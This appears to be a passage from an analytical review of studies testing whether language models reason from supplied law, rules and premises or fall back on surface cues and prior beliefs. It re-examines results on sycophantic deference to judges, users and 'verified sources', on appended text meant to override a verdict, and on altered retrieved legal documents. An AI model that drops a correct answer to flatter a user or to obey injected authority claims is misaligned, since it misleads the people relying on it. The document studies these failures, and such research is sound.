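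A criminal record is almost irrelevant when the only question is which charge applies. A previous conviction for fraud may make a court more severe, but it doesn't turn taking a phone from a pocket into fraud. The record can matter when the question is wider. Chen and colleagues ask models for every applicable provision and sometimes for a sentence. They list repeat offending among the conditions that should change the outcome, and unrelated earlier behaviour among those that should not. An experimenter who reuses this edit therefore has to check what the model is asked to decide.

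The opinions lowered accuracy more. A judge's opinion in favour of a wrong charge reduced the models' accuracy by 19 to 44 percent of its original level. However, Hu and colleagues swap the judge's and lawyer's sentences in their list of samples. The figures are right if the mistake is only in the printed list, but if the prompts had it too, the 19 to 44 percent drop came from a lawyer's opinion. Until somebody checks their public code, the results cannot show whether a judge's opinion affects models more than a lawyer's.

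Two explanations fit a drop of this size. A model may give weight to the judge's view because judges know the law, or it may be responding to the word "fraud", which now appears in the prompt and among the options. Hu and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so these explanations are hard to separate. It would have helped to test opinions that named the correct charge, and sentences that mentioned fraud without endorsing it as the charge, such as a remark that the police station had a poster about fraud.

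Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested both correct and incorrect opinions. They gave 11 models law-exam questions, each followed by a single line in which an undergraduate law student, a third-year law student, a law clerk or a senior legal counsel favoured one option. The line offered no argument and had the same form each time, apart from the person's title and the option favoured.

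Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, answered 46 percent of the questions correctly without help. Its accuracy rose to 98 percent when the senior counsel favoured the right option and fell to 6 percent when the counsel favoured a wrong one. With the undergraduate's opinion, the figures were 74 and 31 percent. The prompt contained the option's letter in all four conditions, so the letter alone can't explain the difference between the counsel and the student. The person's title affected the model's answers, as it would if the model treated the opinion as evidence from a more or less reliable person.

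Qwen-2.5-14B got 35 percent right without help. A right opinion from the undergraduate raised this by 17 points, and a wrong one raised it by 16, so almost the whole effect came from having an extra line in the prompt, whatever the line recommended. A researcher who tested only wrong opinions would have concluded that the model resisted bad advice.

The method may explain some of this. Mammen and colleagues recorded each model's most probable letter as its answer, without having the model write anything. This makes the results exactly repeatable, but it also means that the four reasoning models in the study did not reason before answering. The finding that such models remain susceptible to experts therefore concerns answers given without reasoning.

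A false claim of authority can also mislead newer models that write out their answers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions claiming that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned between 45 and 88 percent of the answers that had been right without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. When Kumar and Chopra varied the wording for the five models with public weights, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" note the most.

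*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The models conformed more to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to those labelled as coming from friends or other language models, even when the experts were wrong. The influence of expert labels is therefore not limited to law, and a cue that depended on legal vocabulary could not produce the same pattern across these tasks.

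### When is it a mistake to defer?

Hu and colleagues count every move towards the judge's wrong opinion as an error. Yet a person who is unsure whether a case is fraud would be foolish to ignore a judge who thinks it is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of mind should be assessed by the evidence available when it happened, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless remark can be true. A model has no access to the answer key, so the judge's mistake does not by itself make deferring to the judge unreasonable.

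Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much deference is reasonable. Suppose that a judge picks the right charge out of four with probability r, and that a mistaken judge is equally likely to pick any of the other three. If the judge says "fraud", then

> new odds of theft against fraud = old odds × (1 − r) ÷ 3r

A model should switch its answer from theft to fraud if its original odds in favour of theft were lower than 3r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the probability that the person who says fraud is right. The threshold is 27 to 1 for a judge who is right 90 percent of the time and 2 to 1 for a pupil who is right 40 percent of the time. For somebody who guesses, it is 1 to 1, so the opinion carries no information. A model that began at 10 to 1 in favour of theft should therefore switch if the judge says fraud, but not if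 the pupil does.

The calculation gives the judge's opinion too much weight, because mistaken judges are more likely to choose a closely related charge than a remote one. If a mistaken judge in a theft case always said "fraud", the 27 to 1 would shrink to 9 to 1. The formula also assumes that the judge and the model don't tend to misread the same cases in the same way. Still, it shows that judging the model's deference fairly requires knowing how confident the model was before it received the opinion. In the stolen-phone case, with its two-line statute, that confidence ought to be far above 27 to 1, and a switch to fraud would be a plain error. Among thousands of real cases with three similar charges as options, some will be less clear.

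*BASIL* (2025) builds on this idea by comparing how far a model's beliefs move with how far they should move under Bayes' rule. This comparison doesn't require the correct answer. In legal cases, such a measure could distinguish a model that gives a judge's opinion appropriate weight from one that abandons a near-certain conclusion because a judge disagrees.

Some of the behaviour of recent models resembles sensible updating. Shapira and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on questions that each model had answered correctly, adding to each question a claim in favour of a wrong option. When the prompt gave the source's past record, the models followed sources with better records more often. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The models behaved much the same whether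 the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against flattery as the explanation. However, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which fits less well with sensible updating.

Their results can show that models take the quality of a source into account, but hardly that they give it the right weight. The models could answer these questions correctly on their own. Shapira and colleagues describe the failure as giving a bare assertion too much weight.

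Legal decisions involve considerations that Bayes' rule leaves out. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, start from the principle that a judge must hear both sides, which would be pointless if neither side could change the judge's mind. But the decision must also be the judge's own, so always siding with the better advocate is as bad as never listening. They chose 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which appeal judges had disagreed, because persuasion has a proper role where competent lawyers differ. When a question is straightforward and has one right answer, they expect a competent decision-maker to find it whatever the parties argue.

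The charges in the study by Hu and colleagues are questions of the second kind, or at least are marked that way in the answer key. The opinions also contained no argument that a model could examine. The parties to a case are entitled to a decision based on material they have had a chance to answer, and nobody can answer "a judge thinks this is fraud". Finally, the models were told to decide on the facts, so a model that obeyed would set the opinion aside even if it was informative about the likely answer. On balance, deferring was a mistake in most of these cases, but a mistake about which evidence a legal decision may rest on, which is different from an inability to reason.

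A model that defers to a judge may be reasoning in something like a syllogism. Judges usually name the right charge, a judge has named fraud, so the charge is probably fraud. This conclusion depends on a general rule and a particular claim, and it would change if the judge had said "robbery". The model would be using these premises instead of the statute and the facts. Someone who wants the statute applied has good reason to object, but we can't tell from a wrong charge whether the model reasoned this way or merely repeated the last charge it had read about.

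### Position and remedies

Hu and colleagues also examined position, which offers a cleaner test than expertise. A judge's opinion is equally reliable at the top or bottom of a case file. If a model follows it in one place and ignores it in the other, the judge's reliability, the statute and the facts can't explain the difference. Position is then a surface cue in the strict sense. For the same reason, Suttle and Lillis changed the order in which their model judges read the two sides' arguments.

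Hu and colleagues also tried three remedies. They retrieved the relevant law and added it to the prompt, asked for a chain of thought, and supplied worked examples. Their summary of the worked-example results disagrees with their own table. Of the four models in the table, which omits GPT-3.5, three improved with worked examples and one, Farui, got worse. These results support only the claim that examples help some models, and give no reason to expect the same from a model trained specially for law.

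Each remedy has a limitation that is easy to miss because of how the study is arranged. Retrieving the law helps if the search finds the right provision. But finding the wrong one is among the mistakes that Hu and colleagues set out to imitate, so retrieval can also introduce the kind of error it is meant to fix. On the EU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 27 points from correct documents and lost more than 56 when the documents were altered.

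A chain of thought lets a model check each condition of a crime against the facts, but it also lets the model construct a justification for whatever the judge said. Molfetta and colleagues suspect that this second effect dominates in reasoning models, because GPT-OSS 120B resisted altered law less well than Llama-3.1 8B. However, those two models differ in much more than their training to reason, and earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Suttle and Lillis, found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. The two results may be compatible, because resisting a weak argument takes reasoning ability, while spotting a false date in an official document takes knowledge of the real date. The chain-of-thought and worked-example prompts helped little when Chen and colleagues brought them back for GPT-5.2.

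Any such remedy also risks losing the useful updating described earlier. Shapira and colleagues measured this by suggesting the correct answer to questions the models had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer 21 percent of the time when the user suggested it and 27 percent when a trustworthy source did. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 percent of the time. Opus 5 looks far better on the usual test of sycophancy, but it also rejected most of the corrections it should have accepted. Instructions not to defer to the user also reduced deference to reliable sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models.

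Gemini-3.1-Pro's resistance to the "verified source" raises the same question. It may have detected the error in the note, or it may ignore notes. Kumar and Chopra recommend that future tests measure both the rejection of false claims and the use of correct evidence. For the legal experiment, that would mean running every case both with a judge who names the right charge and with one who names a wrong charge, then checking whether a remedy reduces the harm from the wrong charge without losing the benefit of the right one.

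### From unstable answers to "no syllogism"

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models perform deduction when they decide a case. They showed that the answers of five older models often depended on something other than the applicable law and the original facts. That is a serious defect in anything meant to assist a court, whatever its cause. But concluding that the models do not reason by syllogism would require more evidence than the study provides.

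The argument assumes that legal experts would overlook the same disturbances and decide by logic, but the study did not test any experts. A lawyer would probably read past a typing error, but a junior lawyer who was told that a judge considered the case a fraud might waver. If trained lawyers also lost some accuracy in that situation, nobody would infer that they had no grasp of deduction.

The division into three steps is also less informative than it appears, because it reflects where the experimenters put the new text, and a model reads the whole prompt before it answers. Naming fraud in the question, inserting a lie into the facts and quoting a judge who says "fraud" count as attacks on three different steps, but each adds something associated with fraud. A model that tended to favour whichever charge the prompt suggested would fail at all three. So would a model that read the law and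 the facts correctly but then gave too much weight to hints. The drops in accuracy can't show which step is faulty unless each edit is paired with a control that differs from it only in the part under test.

Passing the test would also prove little. As Chen and colleagues point out, the study uses only edits that leave the correct charge unchanged, so a model that answered "theft" to every case would lose no accuracy. To detect such a model, the experimenter has to change the case so that the original charge is no longer correct.

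## Changes that should alter the answer

If A knocks B down to get the phone, the theft becomes a robbery. A model that recognises the original story and repeats its usual charge will miss the change. Chen and colleagues wrote edits like this for Chinese criminal law, along with edits that should not change the answer. The edits that should change it fall into four kinds, which the stolen-phone case can illustrate.

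| What changes | Edit to the stolen-phone case | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| An element of the offence, such as the conduct or the amount taken | A knocks B down to get the phone | Robbery replaces theft |
| State of mind | A takes the phone in the belief that it is A's own | No theft, because A did not mean to take someone else's property |
| An exception or condition | A goes to the police and confesses | Theft remains, and the provision on surrender now applies too |
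| The boundary between similar offences | A pretends to be a repairer, and B hands the phone over | Fraud replaces theft |

Chen and colleagues ask for a full list of the articles that apply, not a single charge, because surrender adds a provision without removing the offence. Specific provisions of the criminal code define the offences, and general provisions cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending. If A surrenders, the correct list also includes Article 67.

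Their main set contains 8,000 pairs of short cases, each with the correct articles before and after the edit. For misleading additions, they used real judgments instead. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and for LexGuard, a system that Chen and colleagues built around the same model.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that should change the answer | Change alignment | 0.74 | 0.84 |
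| Misleading additions that should not | Invariance | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Groups of similar offences | Exact choice of articles | 59% | 89% |

GPT-5.2's two scores measure different things on different cases, so they don't establish that it behaves much like the unstable model, which changes its answer whatever the edit. At face value, the scores mean that GPT-5.2 revises its answer three times in four when it should, and keeps it only once in seventeen when it should.

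### What the scores measure

Chen and colleagues scored change alignment by comparing each list with the articles that are correct after the edit. The score of 0.74 therefore measures correctness, and unstable answers alone could not produce it.

In the sample record, a single edit to a bribery case adds an intermediary, a benefit that the briber wanted and a surrender. The only stated effect on the correct answer is that Article 67 now applies to one suspect. The score averages over specific and general provisions, so a model that overlooked the surrender could still get credit for the bribery article. A model could also add Article 67 only because the word "surrender" usually appears with that article.

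Chen and colleagues also report a stricter score, the share of cases in which the model lists exactly the new set of articles. A model that ignored the edits would get zero, and GPT-5.2 got 0.69. However, the published figures don't fit the definition, which makes it hard to treat the 0.69 as strong evidence that the model responds to the facts. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on exact lists (0.7361) than on alignment (0.7359), which gives partial credit. That should be impossible if both scores cover the same cases, because an exact list also earns full marks for alignment.

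The "exact" score is probably not for exact lists but actually the average for the remaining pairs, in which the edit should not change the answer. That would explain why, for GPT-5.2 with each of three prompts and for LexGuard, the overall score is about 62 percent of the alignment score plus 38 percent of the "exact" score. It also fits the part of the set that Chen and colleagues break down by type of edit, where about 60 percent of the pairs call for a change.

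If so, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 on edits that should change the answer and 0.69 on edits that should not, in short cases of the same kind. These scores are reconstructed from rounded figures, and only the original data could confirm them. They would fit a model that evaluates each case independently and does about equally well on both kinds of edit.

The 0.06 comes from much harder material. Chen and colleagues took real judgments, from collections in which about five articles apply to each case, and appended text meant to override the decision, such as an invented authority or a demand for a particular verdict. An answer counted as unchanged only if the whole list stayed the same. Suppose that a model lists five articles and has the same chance, p, of keeping each one:

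> Chance of an unchanged list = p⁵

With p = 0.57, the result is 0.06, so a model could keep more than half of its articles each time and still get GPT-5.2's score. Any articles it added would lower the score further. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often the list changed when GPT-5.2 was given the same judgment twice, so some of the instability may be unrelated to the additions to the judgment.

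Of the full lists that GPT-5.2 had right at the start, 56 percent were wrong after the addition, but that percentage covers very few cases. GPT-5.2 was right both before and after the addition in only 0.8 percent of cases. Together, these figures imply that about 2 percent of its lists were right at the start (0.0082 ÷ 0.4375).

In the test with similar offences, GPT-5.2 had to pick the articles that applied from a group of related ones, such as those on theft and fraud. The test was meant to measure confusion between them, but most of the errors were omissions. GPT-5.2 omitted an applicable article in 39 percent of cases and chose a similar but wrong one in only 6 percent.

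LexGuard and GPT-5.2 may not have been tested on the same set of cases. LexGuard's percentages match 55 exact answers, 6 omissions and 1 wrong choice in 62 cases. GPT-5.2's percentages cannot come from 62 cases, but they fit 391. If LexGuard answered a smaller set, some of its 30-point lead could be due to easier cases.

### Handing the logic to a solver

LexGuard separates reading a case from applying the law to it. Language models first translate the statutes into formal conditions, which all have the same shape:

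> article applies ∧ clause applies ⇒ range of penalties

Two copies of GPT-5.2, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, then read the case, extract facts and propose articles. Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests each article's conditions against those facts and discards the articles that fail. If the two sides' facts are incompatible, Z3 identifies the conflict and the system goes back to the text.

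Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver tries the clauses on drug trafficking in order of severity. It rejects those for large quantities, for 10 to 50 grams (at least seven years), and for small quantities with serious circumstances. That leaves a maximum of three years. With twenty grams instead of two, the solver would have to return at least seven years. In this part of the system, the major premise governs the answer by construction. The formal conditions do not mention the defendant's wealth or gender, so these can affect the result only if they affect the facts that the models extract.

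The example goes wrong at the extraction step. According to the case description, the man had earlier been in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment, and the police arrested him before he confessed. Both copies of GPT-5.2 recorded the detentions as convictions and the arrest as a voluntary surrender. The solver then confirmed that he was a repeat offender, which requires an earlier criminal sentence. Its deduction was valid, but the premise that he had earlier convictions was false.

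LexGuard also did worst where the facts are hardest to extract. It scored 51 percent on the articles that define offences after edits to a suspect's state of mind or role, compared with 81 percent after edits to conduct. A text often states what somebody did but leaves the reader to infer what they intended. However, only 24 pairs involved edits to state of mind or role, and the whole breakdown covers 296 pairs, not 8,000.

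The solver does matter to the system. Removing it lowered the score for specific provisions in real cases from 79 to 61 percent, on a measure that penalizes both omissions and wrong inclusions. GPT-5.2 on its own scored 70 percent in that comparison and 76 in another, so the system's gain over the plain model was between three and nine points. The results under misleading additions are harder to accept, because LexGuard's headline score on the same measure is 0.56 but its score never exceeds 0.35 for any type of addition.

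### When the law changes

Most of these edits alter the facts, but altering the law tests more directly whether the major premise determines the answer. Molfetta and colleagues altered European Union acts. Mistral-3 14B, for example, scored 53 percent from memory, 87 percent with the correct documents and 20 percent with the altered ones.

The effect depended on what the question was about. For questions about whether one act extends the validity of another, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 100 percent with the correct documents to 7 percent with altered ones. For questions about whether one act extends the application of another, it fell from 97 to 44 percent.

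The effect also grew with the amount of altered text. As the altered share of the passages rose from 20 to 100 percent, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 36 to 15 percent on EU law and from 65 to 51 percent on medical questions. A model that weighs the content of its documents would show this gradual decline, but so might a model that picks up one misleading phrase, since more altered passages contain more such phrases. Counting how often the model chose the answer that the altered law supports would help distinguish the two explanations, but accuracy counts all wrong answers alike.

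Molfetta and colleagues also changed which answer was correct without changing the law. In multiple-choice questions from the law sections of MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark from 2021, they replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct, which made that statement the right answer. Accuracy fell from 87 to 52 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 78 to 46 percent for GPT-OSS 120B.

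When the researchers instead removed the question and left only the options, the two models still picked the correct one 65 and 60 percent of the time. They did better without a question than when the familiar correct option was missing. Molfetta and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the wording of the options. These questions may also have been in the models' training data, because MMLU has been public for years. Either way, a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that the model worked it out from the facts and the law.

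The order was reversed on the medical questions, where Gemini scored 63 percent with the correct option missing and 52 percent with no question. One possible reason is that law exams often ask for the best available answer, so a second-best option can look acceptable when the best one is missing.

### A language in which plus means minus

The altered EU documents leave a model with two defensible answers, one based on the supplied text and one based on the real law. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this ambiguity by giving models the complete rules of a small programming language. The models were told to use only those rules and assume they were correct, so a model that followed its memory instead was wrong.

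In one version of the language, familiar signs exchange meanings. Plus means subtract and minus means add. Multiplication and division also change places, as do "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". Take this program:

> x = 10
> y = 3
> ans = x + y

The value of ans is 13 under ordinary rules and 7 under the exchanged rules. This is the same kind of edit as exchanging the names "theft" and "fraud" in the imaginary statute, except that the model cannot reasonably treat this exchange as a misprint.

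A second version, which serves as a control, replaces the usual signs and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen. The letters have no familiar meaning in programming, so a model has to get their meanings from the rules. If a model succeeds with the new letters but fails when plus means minus, an inability to read or apply rules can't explain the failure.

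Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested beforehand whether models understood the notation, by having them match formal rules to plain descriptions. Most models got nearly all of these right under every version of the rules, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80 to 90 percent on one form of the task.

The main test used 162 hand-adapted programs with a median length of 19 lines. To get a program right, a model had to give the correct final value of every variable. Each program came with either a coarse set of rules or a finer set that spelled out every small step. The table gives the percentage of programs each model got right with each set. The models in the first four rows wrote out their steps because they were prompted to, and the rest are reasoning models.

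| Model | Ordinary rules (coarse / fine) | Exchanged meanings (coarse / fine) | New letters (coarse / fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 / 68 | 2 / 4 | 48 / 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77 / 69 | 8 / 3 | 56 / 33 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 / 65 | 2 / 3 | 38 / 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 81 / 58 | 2 / 2 | 40 / 29 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
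| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 / 89 | 2 / 2 | 58 / 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

The scores under ordinary rules are weak evidence of rule-following. When given no rules, GPT-5-mini got every program right and QwQ 32B got 93 percent right, because they had already learned what the signs mean. A statute quoted in a prompt is similarly redundant if the model has already learned the law.

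The contrast between swapped meanings and new letters is the strongest evidence so far that a surface cue can override a stated premise. DeepSeek-Llama 70B got 58 percent of the programs right when the signs were new letters, but 2 percent when familiar signs had swapped meanings. The researchers had specified the cue in advance, and the score with new letters shows that the model could often apply rules it had just read.

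A model can score 2 percent and still follow the new rules most of the time, because one error can make a whole program's result wrong. Suppose that a program has ten operations with exchanged meanings and that errors are independent. A model that applied the right rule 68 percent of the time would then get only 2 percent of programs right (0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). With new letters, a score of 58 percent would correspond to about 95 percent per operation. On these assumptions, the old meaning of plus interferes often, but the model still follows the supplied rule more often than not. Comparing each wrong value with the ordinary rules' result would help show how often the old meanings caused the error.

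How well models followed a rule also depended on how the researchers had written it. With exchanged meanings, QwQ 32B got 71 percent of programs right under the coarse rules and 7 percent under the fine ones. o3-mini did better under the fine rules.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost no accuracy when the meanings changed, which refutes the general claim that language models cannot follow an unfamiliar rule when it conflicts with a familiar association. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the low scores in the table are poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

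On large, randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69 percent right under ordinary rules. With exchanged meanings, it got 26 percent under the coarse rules and 39 percent under the fine ones. Length explains the errors under ordinary rules, but not the further drop. It did better with new letters, at 49 and 47 percent respectively, so familiar meanings probably still interfered when there was a lot to keep track of.

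Another task required the model to write out every rule it applied and the value of every variable after each step. Only four models got any of these records completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best, got 25 percent right under the coarse rules, whether the meanings were ordinary, exchanged or new. Its failures under those rules had more to do with keeping a long, exact record than with old associations.

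### When the altered rule makes no difference

An altered rule tests a model only if the correct answer depends on it. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used the same programming language for an easier task, in which models had to say whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. The researchers made five faulty versions of each of 491 working programs. These versions divided by zero, computed a remainder with zero as the divisor, used an undeclared variable, or put one of two loop commands outside a loop.

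DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 71 percent on this task with exchanged meanings and fine rules, after getting 3 percent of the hand-adapted programs right under the same conditions. The higher score may not be an improvement, because only division by zero clearly depends on an exchanged sign. For the other four faults and the working programs, the answer is mostly the same with or without the exchange, so a model that ignored it could get five cases in six right, or 83 percent. The best score on hand-adapted programs with exchanged meanings, across 16 combinations of model and prompt, was 81 percent.

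The overall scores are therefore compatible with models answering as if the signs had not been swapped. The drop in accuracy on division by zero after the swap is more informative, and it supports Marinov and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on what they learned in training.

The choice of faults also explains why new symbols hurt performance more than exchanged meanings did this time, the reverse of the earlier result. The new symbols replaced the loop commands as well as the arithmetic signs, while the exchange did not change the loop commands. A fairer comparison would use only programs whose outcome depends on an exchanged sign, just as the charge in the stolen-phone case depends on which offence the statute calls theft.

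## Same form, different content: the effect of belief

When Thimmaiah and colleagues redefined plus to mean minus, many models kept reverting to its usual meaning. Knowledge of the world can interfere with reasoning from a stated premise in the same way. Someone who knows that whales swim may hesitate to accept a valid argument that they walk. To measure this interference, researchers keep the form of an argument and change its content.

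### Logic and belief in four combinations

An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be believable or unbelievable. Four arguments from the first section cover the combinations.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (AAA-1) | All birds have feathers, robins are birds, so robins have feathers | All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk |
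| Invalid (AAA-2) | All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects |

Someone who judges only the form gives the same answer across each row, while judging only the conclusion gives the same answer down each column, which is right for robins and mice but wrong for whales and roses.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard ran the classic experiment with people in 1983. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reports that their participants accepted invalid arguments about 90 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

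Believing a conclusion can make an invalid argument seem valid. If all students read, and some people who read also write essays, it seems to follow that some students write essays. But if all students read, and some people who read are professors, hardly anyone concludes that some students are professors, even though the argument has the same invalid form.

Invalid arguments show the effect of belief more clearly than valid ones. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, because true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. Someone who rejects the whale argument may be objecting to the premise "all mammals walk" because they think "valid" also means that the premises are true. The invalid rose and mouse arguments have only true premises, so a false premise can't explain why people treat them differently.

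Belief bias doesn't have to mean that people reason badly. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call both valid and invalid arguments valid, without making them worse at telling the two apart. A language model's answers could likewise depend partly on the premises and partly on what it already believes.

### The first major test on a language model

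Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published a preprint in 2022 and a journal version in 2024. In the preprint, they tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They wrote new syllogisms because the classic ones are online and might have been in Chinchilla's training data.

Each form came in three versions. In the first, all guns are weapons and all weapons are dangerous, so all guns are dangerous. In the second, which reverses each statement, all dangerous things are weapons and all weapons are guns, so all dangerous things are guns. The third uses made-up words such as "zoct" and "spuff". All three of these arguments are valid, and the team built invalid ones in the same way.

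The researchers inferred Chinchilla's answers from probabilities rather than having it write them out. They measured how much each syllogism raised the probability of the two possible verdicts compared with a neutral context, and took the verdict whose probability rose more as the model's answer. This adjustment reduces the advantage of a verdict that is more likely whatever the question.

Chinchilla leaned strongly towards "valid" when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and strongly towards "invalid" when it did not. It also leaned towards "valid" when the words were nonsense. The preprint compared this behaviour with published results from people and found a belief bias in the same direction.

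The researchers had named the cue and predicted its direction beforehand, so this is good evidence that belief influenced Chinchilla's verdicts. It is weaker evidence about how, because the premises in the reversed versions are false too, and Chinchilla may have been responding to them rather than to the conclusions.

In a simpler task from the same study, the model had to complete sentences such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are ...". Chinchilla did better than chance only when the completed statement was true in the real world. But true statements are also more probable as text, so a model could favour them without using the first half of the sentence. The syllogism task rules out this explanation because its possible answers are the same whether the argument is about guns or zoct.

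Content can also affect performance when there is no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but people choose 3 more often than 7. They do much better when the rule is that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21, and Chinchilla also did better with realistic rules. Familiar situations may help people and models reason, or may let them recall whom to check without working through the rule.

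### Measuring belief bias with unequal groups

Poddar and colleagues studied the same question in models available in 2025. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. The 14 models they tested scored between 51.9 percent (Llama 3.2 1B) and 99.6 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on the 160 arguments.

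Their measure of belief bias is a subtraction:

> Gap = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models. It was under 2 points for the four most accurate models.

With equal numbers of arguments in the four groups, the subtraction would work well. A model that always answered "invalid" would get half the arguments right where logic and belief agree and half where they conflict, for a gap of zero. But Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made the groups very unequal. Their published totals imply these numbers:

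| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

On this set, always answering "invalid" is correct on 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief supposedly agree, and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict. This strategy ignores what the syllogisms say, yet it produces a gap of 52 percentage points, larger than that of any model in the study.

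One of their own examples shows the problem. The premises are that all calculators are machines and all computers are calculators, and the conclusion is that some machines are not computers. The argument is invalid but its conclusion is true, so logic and belief conflict. In the nonsense version, the conclusion is that some zimons are not glorps. Nobody has beliefs about zimons, yet this version counts as one where logic and belief agree. Moreover, Chinchilla had treated nonsense much like believable content.

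The effect on the results is large. Poddar and colleagues report each model's precision and recall, two standard measures from which we can calculate how often the model accepted valid and invalid arguments. We can then use these rates to calculate the gap the model would have shown if believability had made no difference.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Reported gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
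|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0.3% | +28 | +30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −14 | −25 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent belief bias, one of the strongest in the study, is entirely explained by its tendency to answer "invalid". The figures imply that it accepted about 38 percent of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 44 percent of the other valid ones, whereas belief bias would lead it to accept more of the believable ones.

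Gemma 3 has the reverse problem, because its habit of accepting most arguments of any kind seems to have hidden an ordinary belief bias. That habit alone should have produced a gap of about −25, where a negative gap means better performance when logic and belief conflict. The reported gap is also negative but 11 points higher, which suggests that belief bias raised it.

In the same calculation for all 14 models, response bias accounts for almost 7 of the 10.8 points. About 4 points remain, so the models probably did have some belief bias, but much less than 10.8 points' worth. Belief bias is clearer in some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where response bias explains only about 2 of the 12.5 points.

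Poddar and colleagues also report a "natural language" score, which marks the models' answers by whether the conclusion was believable. The models averaged 56 percent on this score and 82 percent on logic. The researchers conclude that models excel at logic but struggle to judge plausibility, the opposite of people. However, both scores come from the same answers, and the prompt asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

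A perfect logician would score 51 percent on that measure, because validity and believability match in 82 of the 160 arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7 percent, close to what a model that judged validity correctly would score. Always answering "invalid" would score 76 percent. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest, at 73.7 percent, and accepted only 16 percent of valid arguments. Testing whether these models can judge plausibility would require asking them to judge it directly.

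The nonsense variants are more useful for a direct comparison, which needs no believability labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to the meaningful and nonsense versions of an argument 99.2 percent of the time. Since it was also right almost every time, its answers can hardly have depended on what these arguments were about. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching answers 92 percent of the time, more often than the far more accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but this was because it rejected nearly every argument.

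### A competition to separate logic from belief

SemEval, a long-running series of competitions for language-processing systems, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to this problem. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost evenly among the four groups. They varied the wording heavily. One invalid argument begins "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish" and ends with the true conclusion that every canine is a mammal. Other versions of the task added irrelevant premises, used 12 languages, or did both.

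The organisers defined two measures to distinguish a tendency to favour one answer from an effect of belief. In the formulas below, VB is a system's accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions, IU is its accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable ones, and so on.

> Validity gap = ½ (|VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)
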